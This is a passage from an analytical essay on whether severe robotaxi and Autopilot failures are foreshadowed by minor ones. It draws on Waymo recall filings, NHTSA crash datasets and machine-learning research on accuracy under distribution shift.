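The third effect is that shared software can make one flaw appear in many cars at once. Koopman described this to Yoshida as a common-cause failure. For example, suppose 100 cars pass each of many confusing lane closures. If every car independently has a 2% chance of driving into the closed lane, an average of two cars drive in per closure, and seven or more do so at only about one closure in 250. If the cars all react identically, all 100 drive in at 2% of closures and none do at the rest. The average is still two cars per closure, but the failures come in bursts.

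When a flaw appears in many cars at once, there is less time to learn from a harmless case before a severe one. If one entry in 100 ends in a severe crash, a flaw that first appears in one car has a 1% chance of causing severe harm that day. The chance is about 7% if it first appears in seven cars, and 63% if it first appears in 100.

Software updates can also introduce failures in a fleet that isn't growing at all. A good log should help to tell these four sources apart:

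| Source of new failures | Pattern to expect in the log |
|---|---|
| More miles | New kinds appear in old areas as well as new ones, and fewer of them per mile as time goes on |
| New cities or road types | New kinds appear soon after the expansion, and only on the new roads |
| Shared software | Several cars fail in the same way on the same day |
| An update | Failures begin with the release, in every city that has the trigger |

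Waymo's recalls allow only a crude check of the first pattern. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026) gives the number of recalls as of June, which implies three in roughly the first 100 million miles. Five more came in about the next 200 million, including an estimate for the miles since September. The rate per mile has barely fallen, but it should fall noticeably if a company keeps repairing a fixed stock of faults. This is weak evidence that new roads and new software are adding faults. There have been very few recalls, though, and a company or regulator may decide on a recall long after the fault first appeared.

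### Floodwater in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the event in San Antonio, one of Waymo's newer cities.

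The car had perceived the danger, but it decided to slow down instead of stopping. Waymo describes this as a fault on higher-speed roads, which suggests that the software treated floods differently on slower streets. On the same day, Waymo introduced "additional" restrictions on driving where floods were likely, so presumably it already had some and its engineers had considered flooded roads, even if no car had yet driven into one. In ISO 21448's terms, this was probably a known type of scenario that the software handled badly.

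The recall covers software dating back to March 2022, though that date may only mark the oldest driverless software still in the fleet. If the fault was there from the start, it went unnoticed for four years until a flood triggered it. We can't tell from a single event whether the new city or the extra miles exposed the fault, since a car could also have met a flood on a fast road in a city where the fleet already operated.

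Waymo's immediate remedy was to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, using weather controls and map changes. NHTSA replied that Waymo still had to file an amended report describing the final remedy. The restriction makes encounters with floods rarer but leaves the error in the software, so a car may still drive into a flood that nobody forecast. With fewer encounters, Waymo also has less evidence of whether its cars still mishandle floods.

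### Freeway construction zones

The freeway failures began in Phoenix, where Waymo has carried passengers longer than anywhere else. A Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone on April 11, 2026, and five more did so on April 19. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the cars didn't recognize the signs. Highway authorities had planned these closures, so in principle Waymo could have put them on its maps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars notice and respond to closures.

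Those measures did not prevent a larger cluster of incidents. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes under construction. Waymo says the software may have wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

The recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo began updating the cars' software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25. The new software was supposed to recognize construction zones more reliably, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had driven into a construction zone.

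The 13 entries are a minimum, because Waymo also considered "other events" that the filing mentions but does not describe. Some of the cars were carrying passengers. Elliot Slade, who was in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose car sped through a construction zone in May while police pursued it.

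These events look more like failures on a new road type than failures in a new city. Waymo had years of experience in Phoenix and the Bay Area, and its cars must have met thousands of cones and closure signs on ordinary streets. On a freeway, the car approaches the same objects faster, and a sudden stop is more dangerous. A rule that puts avoiding other hazards first could be sensible almost everywhere on a freeway and still send the car between two cones. The repairs suggest at least two errors, one in recognizing closures and one in ranking them against other hazards, so the Phoenix and Bay Area entries may not count as the same failure under the repair rule.

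### The failures come back

Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes again by autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the next recall filing, 26E086, which lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury. Wilkins adds that Waymo had made an update on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", three days before three cars drove into lanes marked off with cones.

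The California DMV gave reporters its own list of incidents, including one in which three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to November 5, so it may be a separate event from the one on November 9 or the same event with a different date. In another incident, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass police conducting a traffic break. Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

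In a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across every lane with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them, often so that crews can clear debris. Hogan admits in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* to being confused by a first traffic break, but slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway. Traffic breaks may well have been new to Waymo's cars, since they happen mainly on freeways and a driver can go years without seeing one. A person can handle one by applying a more general rule, such as not overtaking a police car that seems to be blocking the road. A driving system that had learned the same rule wouldn't need to have seen a traffic break before.

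California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed recall 26E086 on November 19, with no software remedy ready.

It is hard to tell how much the June repair achieved. The filing lists 13 entries in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn. The daily rates are similar, but freeway driving was restricted for part of the spring period, and Waymo hasn't published its freeway mileage for either period. The public list has no entries between June 25 and October 1. The repair may have worked for 14 weeks until conditions or software changed, or the count in the new filing may start in October.

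Either way, the autumn entries were not new in any sense that matters for safety. Waymo could have foreseen them, because the trigger was on record, the outward behavior was the same, and the company knew that earlier repairs had been incomplete.

Tesla's trailer crashes in Florida also happened on a type of road that didn't suit the software, but individual customers took the cars there. Waymo decides which roads its whole fleet may use, so it can open freeways gradually, watch what happens and withdraw within a day. That control should make the first failures on a new type of road easier to find. Waymo did find them, but its repairs in 2026 didn't last.

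### An officer hidden from view

Waymo's other November recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The article does not say when the collision happened, what the car hit or whether anyone was hurt. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), a Chinese news item based on NHTSA's notice, reports that after stopping for an officer's hand signal, the car might not stay stopped and might enter the intersection without permission. The fault affected software older than an update of September 17, and Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 6.

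The software may have dropped the instruction once it lost sight of the person who gave it, though the published accounts don't confirm this. If so, the error resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past positions whenever it reclassified her. In both cases, the car would have been safer if it had remembered what it had already detected.

Police officers direct traffic in every large city, and trucks and buses often pass in front of them, so Waymo's logs probably contained earlier examples of the trigger. They might also have contained earlier examples of the error, if cars had crept forward at other intersections without hitting anything. Neither account mentions such a case, so this is the only one of the five recalls whose first published event was a collision. It is the best candidate here for a failure with no harmless precedent, but a search of Waymo's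 logs could easily show otherwise.

### A new failure that didn't come from a new city

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Reports came from Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo had opened to the public earlier that year, so the cars' unfamiliarity with local buses seemed a plausible cause.

Waymo gives a different explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

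The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, and the company later identified it as the first known case. It led to no citation, but the first of 12 citations followed three days later. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17. No collisions had occurred.

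Reports may be concentrated in two new cities partly because violations were more likely to be noticed there. Austin's school district had cameras on its buses to record vehicles that ignored the stop arms. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. A district without cameras could have had the same problem and reported nothing.

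The failure also continued after the repair. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it identified came after November 2025. NHTSA opened this query on November 6, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

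NHTSA's public statement that most of the incidents came after the repair is less damning than it sounds, because the period before the repair was short. The monthly rate could have fallen or risen. Suppose there were 100 incidents. If 40 came in the two months before the repair and 60 in the nine or so school months after it, the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to about seven. If only 10 came before the repair, the rate would have doubled from five a month to 10.

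The cause may also have changed. The NTSB is investigating an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the repair. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

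Under the repair rule, this is a different failure from the one in September, although the two look the same in a list of violations. Even a perfect repair of the car's judgment about blocking the bus would not have corrected the worker's answer. Some of the other later incidents may be old failures, caused by an incomplete repair of the original error. NHTSA's query is supposed to determine their causes. Until it does, anywhere from a few to nearly all of them could be repeats of the original error.

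### When the power went out across San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a large power cut hit San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo cars stalled and blocked traffic across the city. Yoshida writes that Waymo had not trained its cars for an outage on this scale. Koopman distinguishes between one dead traffic light and a city full of them. He thinks a car should at minimum stop properly at a single dead light, and he points out that even if 98% of cars get it right, a fleet of 1,000 has 20 in trouble at once.

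Yoshida doesn't explain why the cars stalled, but size alone could turn a harmless behavior into a citywide failure. As in Austin, a Waymo car can send a question to a remote worker when its software is uncertain. Suppose cars do this at every dead traffic light, and 40 workers each take 30 seconds to answer, so they can handle 80 questions a minute in total. Suppose also that during an outage, each car drives for two minutes before it reaches another dead light.

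With 100 cars, the workers receive about 40 questions a minute and can answer them as they arrive. With 800 cars, they can't keep up. They release 80 cars a minute, each of which drives for two minutes, so only about 160 cars are moving at any moment. The other 640 are waiting at intersections, for about eight minutes each. The software, the workers and the outage are the same in both fleets. In this example, the workers start to fall behind at around 200 cars.

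Records from a smaller fleet would not contain this failure, because no single car does anything wrong. Each one stops at a dead traffic light and asks for help, which would be a sensible precaution on an ordinary day. A company could still predict the failure before an outage by multiplying the number of cars by the number of requests each would make. Minor events provide the second number, even though none of them resembles the failure.

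Koopman called the outage a warning of what might happen in a major earthquake, when stalled cars could block ambulances and fire engines. He proposes a full rehearsal in San Francisco, modeled on the emergency exercises that US airports must hold every three years. He argues that such exercises are the only way for planners to find out whether they have missed an assumption. If he is right about the earthquake, the outage was a harmless version of a much worse event, and the continuity thesis would apply to whole fleets as well as to single cars.

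### How new were these failures?

Here are the first three of the four questions for each case, and how long it took for a similar event to follow. The fourth question, whether only the exposure was different, is hard to answer when nobody is known to have been seriously hurt.

| Failure | Trigger on record? | Error on record? | Combination on record? | Next known case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, September 2025 | Very probably | No, an update introduced it | No | 3 days later |
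| Power cut, December 2025 | Single dead lights very probably, a citywide outage no | Unknown | No | None published |
| School bus and wrong remote answer, January 2026 | Yes | No published case | No published case | Unknown |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Probably not on a fast road | No published case | No published case | None listed |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | On ordinary streets, very probably | No published case | No published case | 8 days later |
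| Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Partly, in Phoenix | Partly, in Phoenix | Probably not | The same day |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Yes | Probably | Probably | Within weeks |
| Officer hidden from view, 2026 | Probably | No published case | No published case | None published |

Few of the triggers in this table are exotic. City drivers eventually encounter school buses, road cones, police officers and dead traffic lights. The published record usually lacked an earlier case of the particular mistake. This supports the novelty thesis more for errors than for triggers, although the absence of a published case is weak evidence when only Waymo can search the logs.

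How similar the errors seem depends on how finely we describe them. In San Antonio, at the school buses, and at the intersection with the officer, the car responded to the danger and then went on when it should have stopped or stayed put. Cruise's robotaxi did much the same when it stopped after hitting a pedestrian and then pulled over. Described this broadly, the failure had a precedent by 2023. But Waymo's November 2025 repair of the school-bus error did not fix the one involving the officer, so under the repair rule they are different failures.

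The failures that did repeat did so within a few days, partly because the fleet is large. Between July 2025 and September 2026, Waymo's cars averaged about 12 million miles a month, so a failure that occurs once per 10 million miles would have recurred after about 25 days. In a fleet a tenth as large, it would have taken eight months. Growth brings new failures into the record, but it also shortens the time before a repeat is noticed, provided that somebody is looking for it.

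### Are they the precursors that the continuity thesis expects?

If the continuity thesis is right, a harmless version of a failure should usually come before a harmful one. Four of Waymo's five recalls fit this pattern so far, because the known events behind them involved no reported collision. A car that drives into a construction zone at speed could kill a worker, but the filings list at least 24 cases in which a car did this without killing one.

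But the thesis also requires evidence that such events come before severe crashes, and there can be none if no severe crash has happened. A company that repairs the fault in time may prevent the crash that would have confirmed the warning. The lack of severe crashes doesn't support the novelty thesis either, because the question is where severe crashes come from when they do occur.

The 24 entries also give little evidence of how dangerous each one was. If they were independent, the absence of a crash would rule out only a risk above about 12% per entry, with 95% confidence. Seven of them happened on the same day with the same software, so the actual upper limit is higher. A 5% chance of a severe crash per entry would be very dangerous, but 24 independent entries would still pass without one 29% of the time.

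The California DMV banned the cars from freeways without waiting for better statistics. The cars had entered construction zones without a collision, but the DMV acted because there were workers and equipment in those zones. The ban makes sense only if a future fatal entry would have the same cause as the harmless ones. This is as plausible for closed lanes as it was for the misplaced pole.

The recalls do make a fair test possible later, because they set down a list of known errors before anyone knows which severe crashes will follow. If Waymo's next severe crashes involve closed lanes, floods, school buses or hidden officers, the minor events were warnings. If the crashes involve something that is not on any list, and a search of the company's logs finds nothing similar, the recalls will have addressed real dangers but missed the worst ones.

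## What do complete crash records show beyond the famous cases?

That test requires crashes that haven't happened yet. For now, we can check whether the best-known past crashes are typical. They may well be unusual, because crashes often become famous for being strange. Suppose one severe crash in ten involves a new failure, and such a crash is ten times as likely to become famous as one involving a familiar failure. More than half of the famous crashes (10 in every 19) would then involve new failures.

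In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) warn that the Tempe and San Francisco crashes may not represent the wider record of automated vehicles. The remedy is to examine every crash above a fixed threshold, including unremarkable ones. NHTSA has done this for Tesla's Autopilot, and its Standing General Order makes something similar possible for robotaxis.

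### What 956 Autopilot crashes had in common

NHTSA's investigation EA22002 grew out of an earlier investigation into crashes at emergency scenes. In its closing analysis, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. Analysts worked from video, crash recorders and data logs for the first 446, but relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions of the crashes for the other 510, with video and logs for only some.

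| Kind of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently switched off the steering by accident, leaving cruise control on | 111 | 0 |
| Crash involving FSD Beta, an earlier name for FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: too little information | 131 | 4 |
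| Excluded: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |

The first three kinds account for 467 crashes. NHTSA's closing summary describes the remaining 489 as crashes that lacked data, were another vehicle's fault, happened without Autopilot or were otherwise unrelated. But the 489 also include the FSD Beta crashes and 37 labeled "other", a category that might contain an unprecedented failure. Even if all 37 were unprecedented, they would make up only 6% of the 579 crashes left after the exclusions. None of the 37 was fatal, and 13 of the 14 fatal crashes among the 579 were frontal.

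The 211 frontal crashes support the continuity thesis less strongly than they appear to, because "frontal" describes the collision rather than the software error behind it. The category includes the emergency-scene crashes, the crash into a crossing trailer in Warrenton, and a March 2023 crash in North Carolina in which a Model Y traveling at highway speed hit a child getting off a school bus. Training the software to recognize trailers would not have protected that child, so under the repair rule the 211 crashes contain several different failures.

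The drivers' part in these crashes varied less. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. The hazard was visible for less than two seconds in only eight. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

The table also shows why a total crash count can mislead. None of the 256 crashes that involved lost grip or switched-off automatic steering was fatal, though about 16 would have been if they had been as deadly as frontal crashes. The frontal category had about 15 nonfatal crashes for every fatal one. Tesla would have learned more about its fatal crashes from the nonfatal frontal crashes than from the full list, but NHTSA's counts don't show whether those happened before the fatal ones.

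### Who starts a robotaxi's crashes?

Most robotaxi crashes look quite different from the famous cases. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents NHTSA's classification of 1,493 crashes of automated driving systems from July 2021 to June 2025. Rear-end crashes were the largest group among light vehicles, at 31%, and in 97% of these another vehicle ran into the automated one. In about 60% of crashes that occurred with the automated system engaged, the automated vehicle was standing still.

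Teoh and colleagues read the narratives of 736 such crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 of them to the police. The automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor in 23 of those, or 14%. By their figures, the share was 9% for the milder crashes. We would expect a rise like this if automated vehicles' own errors mattered more in worse crashes, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The set included no deaths and only six crashes with serious injuries, so it can't show whether the rise continues among the most severe crashes.

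Neither study asked whether the errors were new, and nobody seems to have published a classification of robotaxi crashes that does. The newsletter Understanding AI has described enough individual crashes for a rough attempt, in two articles on driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an air bag. *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* examined 45 from mid-February to mid-August 2025, and *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 from then until mid-March 2026.

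| What seems to have caused the crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Mainly another road user | 107 |
| Possibly the Waymo, by stopping or braking in a familiar way | 9 |
| Possibly the Waymo, in a way with no known published precedent | 2 |
| Unclear: the child in Santa Monica | 1 |
| A wheel came off, or a passenger opened a door into a bicycle or scooter | 4 |

Classifying cases as familiar or new is a matter of judgment, and the standard is looser than the repair rule. Of the nine familiar cases, three are stops on narrow streets or between lanes, four involve abrupt or unexplained braking, and one is a stop in a no-stopping zone. In the ninth, a Waymo stopped in a crosswalk in Palo Alto, and a cyclist who had entered against a red light rode into it. In a similar crash, a scooter rider who had entered a crosswalk against the light hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi.

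One of the two failures that looked new happened in October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it. After more than two minutes, an SUV tried to do the same and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Robotaxis had often stopped in traffic before, so the new part was probably the combination of a wrong route and a stop on a freeway. A similar but harmless failure followed in March 2026, when a Waymo reached the edge of its operating area in Miami and blocked a highway ramp for 45 minutes.

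The other happened in Scottsdale, Arizona, the following month. A teenager got out of a Waymo that had been traveling at 35 mph. The car braked hard but ran over the teenager's foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car. The foot wasn't broken. Cruise's car had made the opposite mistake by moving with a person underneath it. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a crash because of what happened to Cruise, which would mean that a lesson from one severe failure contributed to a different one.

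### The most serious crashes of 2026

Most of the injuries in those 123 crashes were minor, so we can learn little from them about the worst failures. The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving commercial robots, provides a small sample of more serious crashes. Entries TMR-0980 to TMR-0985 are six cases from June to October 2026 that Waymo reported to NHTSA as serious. Using consecutive entries avoids selecting only the interesting ones, but the register may not contain every serious crash from those months.

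| Entry | Place and month | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| TMR-0980 | Scottsdale, June | A speeding SUV hit a Waymo that had stopped at a red light |
| TMR-0981 | Las Vegas, July | An SUV hit a Waymo from behind as it slowed for a stop sign |
| TMR-0982 | Miami Beach, July | A car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle flew into a stationary Waymo |
| TMR-0983 | Los Angeles, July | A car hit a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo |
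| TMR-0984 | Los Angeles, September | A speeding SUV drove against traffic and hit a Waymo head-on |
| TMR-0985 | Atlanta, October | A speeding car hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped to yield |

According to Waymo, another road user started each of the six crashes. News reports add two more from the second half of 2026. On August 7, an SUV hit a pedestrian in Dallas and threw him into a Waymo (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). On November 16, a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix, leaving one person with life-threatening injuries (The Machine Record, *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*).

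None of the eight accounts describes an error by a Waymo, familiar or new, but eight crashes are too few to show that such errors are rare. Even if the eight were a random sample, robotaxis could be starting as many as 31% of their serious crashes (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

Sorting crashes by who began them can also hide the most important failures. The San Francisco dragging would count as another road user's crash, because the Nissan hit the woman first. Less than three years later, a human driver's car in Dallas also knocked a pedestrian into a robotaxi, a scenario that Cruise's staff had thought absurd to plan for. The Waymo was in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Neither news report establishes how the Waymo responded, so we can't tell whether its software made an error.

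### The child in Santa Monica

The crash that Understanding AI couldn't assign to either side happened at about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026. A Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and was driving away empty at 17 mph. Five vehicles were lined up in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the fifth, ran between it and the SUV in front, and crossed into the Waymo's path. The car braked but hit her. She walked to the curb with minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

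A child running out from behind a vehicle is one of the most familiar hazards in driving, and the time and place made it more likely. NHTSA noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Waymo says its car slowed to 6 mph before the impact, according to Understanding AI. Stopping distance increases with the square of speed, so a car braking equally hard from 15 mph at the same point would have stopped just short of her.

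If driving at 17 mph past that line of vehicles was an error, Waymo's cars had probably made it many times without a child running out. In that case, the crash would fit the continuity thesis very well. If the speed was reasonable, there may have been no error to classify. After the crash, Waymo's car behaved better than Cruise's had. It stopped almost immediately, and a remote worker called 911 and later directed it to move to the curb.

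NHTSA opened its investigation, PE26001, five days after the crash. The NTSB is also investigating but hasn't determined a probable cause. Claims Journal still mentioned both investigations on November 23, 2026, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since.

### Can software find the unusual crashes?

Teoh and colleagues call reading every report by hand unsustainable as fleets grow. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) uses software to look for patterns in NHTSA's data from 2021 to July 2024, which contained 2,703 rows with 137 fields each. Its two methods are K-means clustering, which puts each record in the group whose average it most resembles, and association rule mining, which looks for conditions that often occur together.

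These methods are better at finding common crashes than new failures. The fields cover details such as how the vehicles were moving, where the damage was and whether air bags deployed. Two crashes could match on all of these even if the driving software had made different errors. K-means also puts every record in some group, so an unusual crash goes unnoticed in the nearest one unless someone checks how far it is from the group's average. Duplicate records can also make one crash look like a pattern. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records and found only 977 separate incidents.

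The narratives include some unusual crashes, but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have searched for them. In January 2026, a safety driver for May Mobility fell asleep in Atlanta with a hand on the steering wheel. According to Understanding AI, the hand kept the car from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant. This crash was at least as strange as many famous ones but much less harmful. Finding many more like it would suggest that new failures occur at every level of severity, as they would in Koopman's scenario of 100,000 rare causes.

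### What the reports leave out

Famous crashes probably make failures look newer than they usually are, but crash reports can leave out what was new about a failure. A short report on the Tempe death might say only that a car hit a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk. The crash would look ordinary because the report would omit that the software kept discarding the pedestrian's tracking history.

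Many reports also lack useful details. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the narratives, and some companies had blacked out the entire text. Tesla's robotaxi reports had almost no useful information when Understanding AI reviewed them in 2026. At least one later report is readable. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* quotes a September account of a robotaxi hitting a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, after which a rider allegedly sought medical care. The account does not indicate whether the software had detected the pothole.

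Companies write these reports, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* warns that they may be incomplete or unverified. Waymo's report on the Scottsdale crash in the sample lists the state as California instead of Arizona. Severity ratings can also be wrong. Waymo rated a May 2024 freeway crash as serious after an allegation of injury, but the highway patrol described the injuries as mild to moderate, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*.

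Even with better reports, there would be few severe crashes to study. Waymo estimates that through December 2025 its cars had 35 fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had, a 92% reduction. These figures imply only about three such crashes in 171 million miles. Even if all three involved familiar failures, new ones could still account for as much as 63% of severe crashes (the upper 95% confidence bound).

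Some large fleets are missing from the public record. Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had driven more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but China's government doesn't publish crash data. In early April, Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove the public's posts about such problems.

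## Do neural networks' errors on unfamiliar inputs track their ordinary errors?

Crash reports rarely identify the software error behind a crash. Errors are easier to study in the laboratory, where researchers can train thousands of neural networks, show each one the same pictures and record every mistake. Most of this work concerns photo classifiers, not cars, but it bears on the dispute because it compares a network's errors on two kinds of data. In-distribution data resemble the training examples, while out-of-distribution data differ from them, perhaps because they come from another city, another camera or worse weather.

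The continuity thesis requires that a network's errors on familiar data carry some information about its errors on unfamiliar data. They should if the two are closely tied, but if they can vary separately, a network that makes very few errors on familiar data could still fail badly on unfamiliar data.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested more than 3,000 trained models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on new examples similar to its training data and on examples shifted away from that data, then plotted one accuracy against the other. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line.

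The line is straight only on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy *p*, written Φ⁻¹(*p*), is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1, and 97.7% has a probit of about 2. The scale stretches the top end, so going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The fit is

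Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + *b*,

where *a* is the slope and *b* the offset. The table gives R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | Newly collected photos of the same classes | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
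| ImageNet, photos in 1,000 classes | Newly collected photos of the same classes | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, training a model for longer, giving it more data of the same kind or changing its size shifted its error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, and the linear relationship between the two stayed the same.

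*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the fit for artificial fog as *a* = 0.834 and *b* = −0.228. A network that gets 95% of clear photos right has a probit of 1.645. Multiplying by 0.834 and subtracting 0.228 gives 1.144, which corresponds to 87.4% accuracy in fog.

| Accuracy on clear photos | Predicted accuracy in fog | Error rate in fog, as a multiple of the clear rate |
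|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.0% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 87.4% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 95.7% | 4.3 |

This favors the continuity thesis in one respect, because whatever reduces ordinary errors also reduces errors in fog. But the fog errors fall more slowly. If 1% of a car's driving were in fog and its perception followed this line, fog would account for about 2% of errors for a 90% accurate network and 4% for a 99% accurate one. As the network improved, a growing share of its errors would come from unusual conditions, so its ordinary errors would be less representative of its errors overall.

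### Why there might be a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which each of two classes is a bell-shaped cloud of points and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and adds a push in a random direction. With enough dimensions, accuracies on the shifted data, plotted against the original accuracies, lie close to a line with slope α/γ. If fog reduced the difference between cats and trucks to 80% of its original size and left the spread unchanged, the slope would be 0.8.

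The proof assumes that the random push is independent of the classifiers. When an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction, the relationship can break down. No adversary chooses the scenes on a road, but crashes are still a selected sample. Of the millions of odd scenes a fleet meets, the few that end in a crash will tend to be those that hit a weakness in the software. A line fitted to average fog may therefore be a poor guide to how the software performs in those scenes.

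*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) summarizes another explanation, by the researchers Mania and Sra. They propose that a line appears under two conditions: individual inputs are about as likely in the shifted data as in the familiar data, and a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. If they are right, the neatest lines come from mild shifts, which mostly change the mix of familiar inputs. Errors would then carry over because little in the shifted data was new. A proponent of the novelty thesis could accept all of these lines and still argue that the worst crashes come from shifts that introduce new kinds of input.

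### Estimating accuracy without labels

A self-driving company that opens in a new city soon has plenty of recordings from its streets but few labels, so it can't measure accuracy there directly. To get around this, Baek and colleagues measured agreement, which is how often two networks give a photo the same label, right or wrong. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Across more than 20 shifted datasets and hundreds of networks, whenever the networks' accuracies on ordinary and shifted data lay on a line, the agreements between pairs of networks did too, with nearly the same slope and offset.

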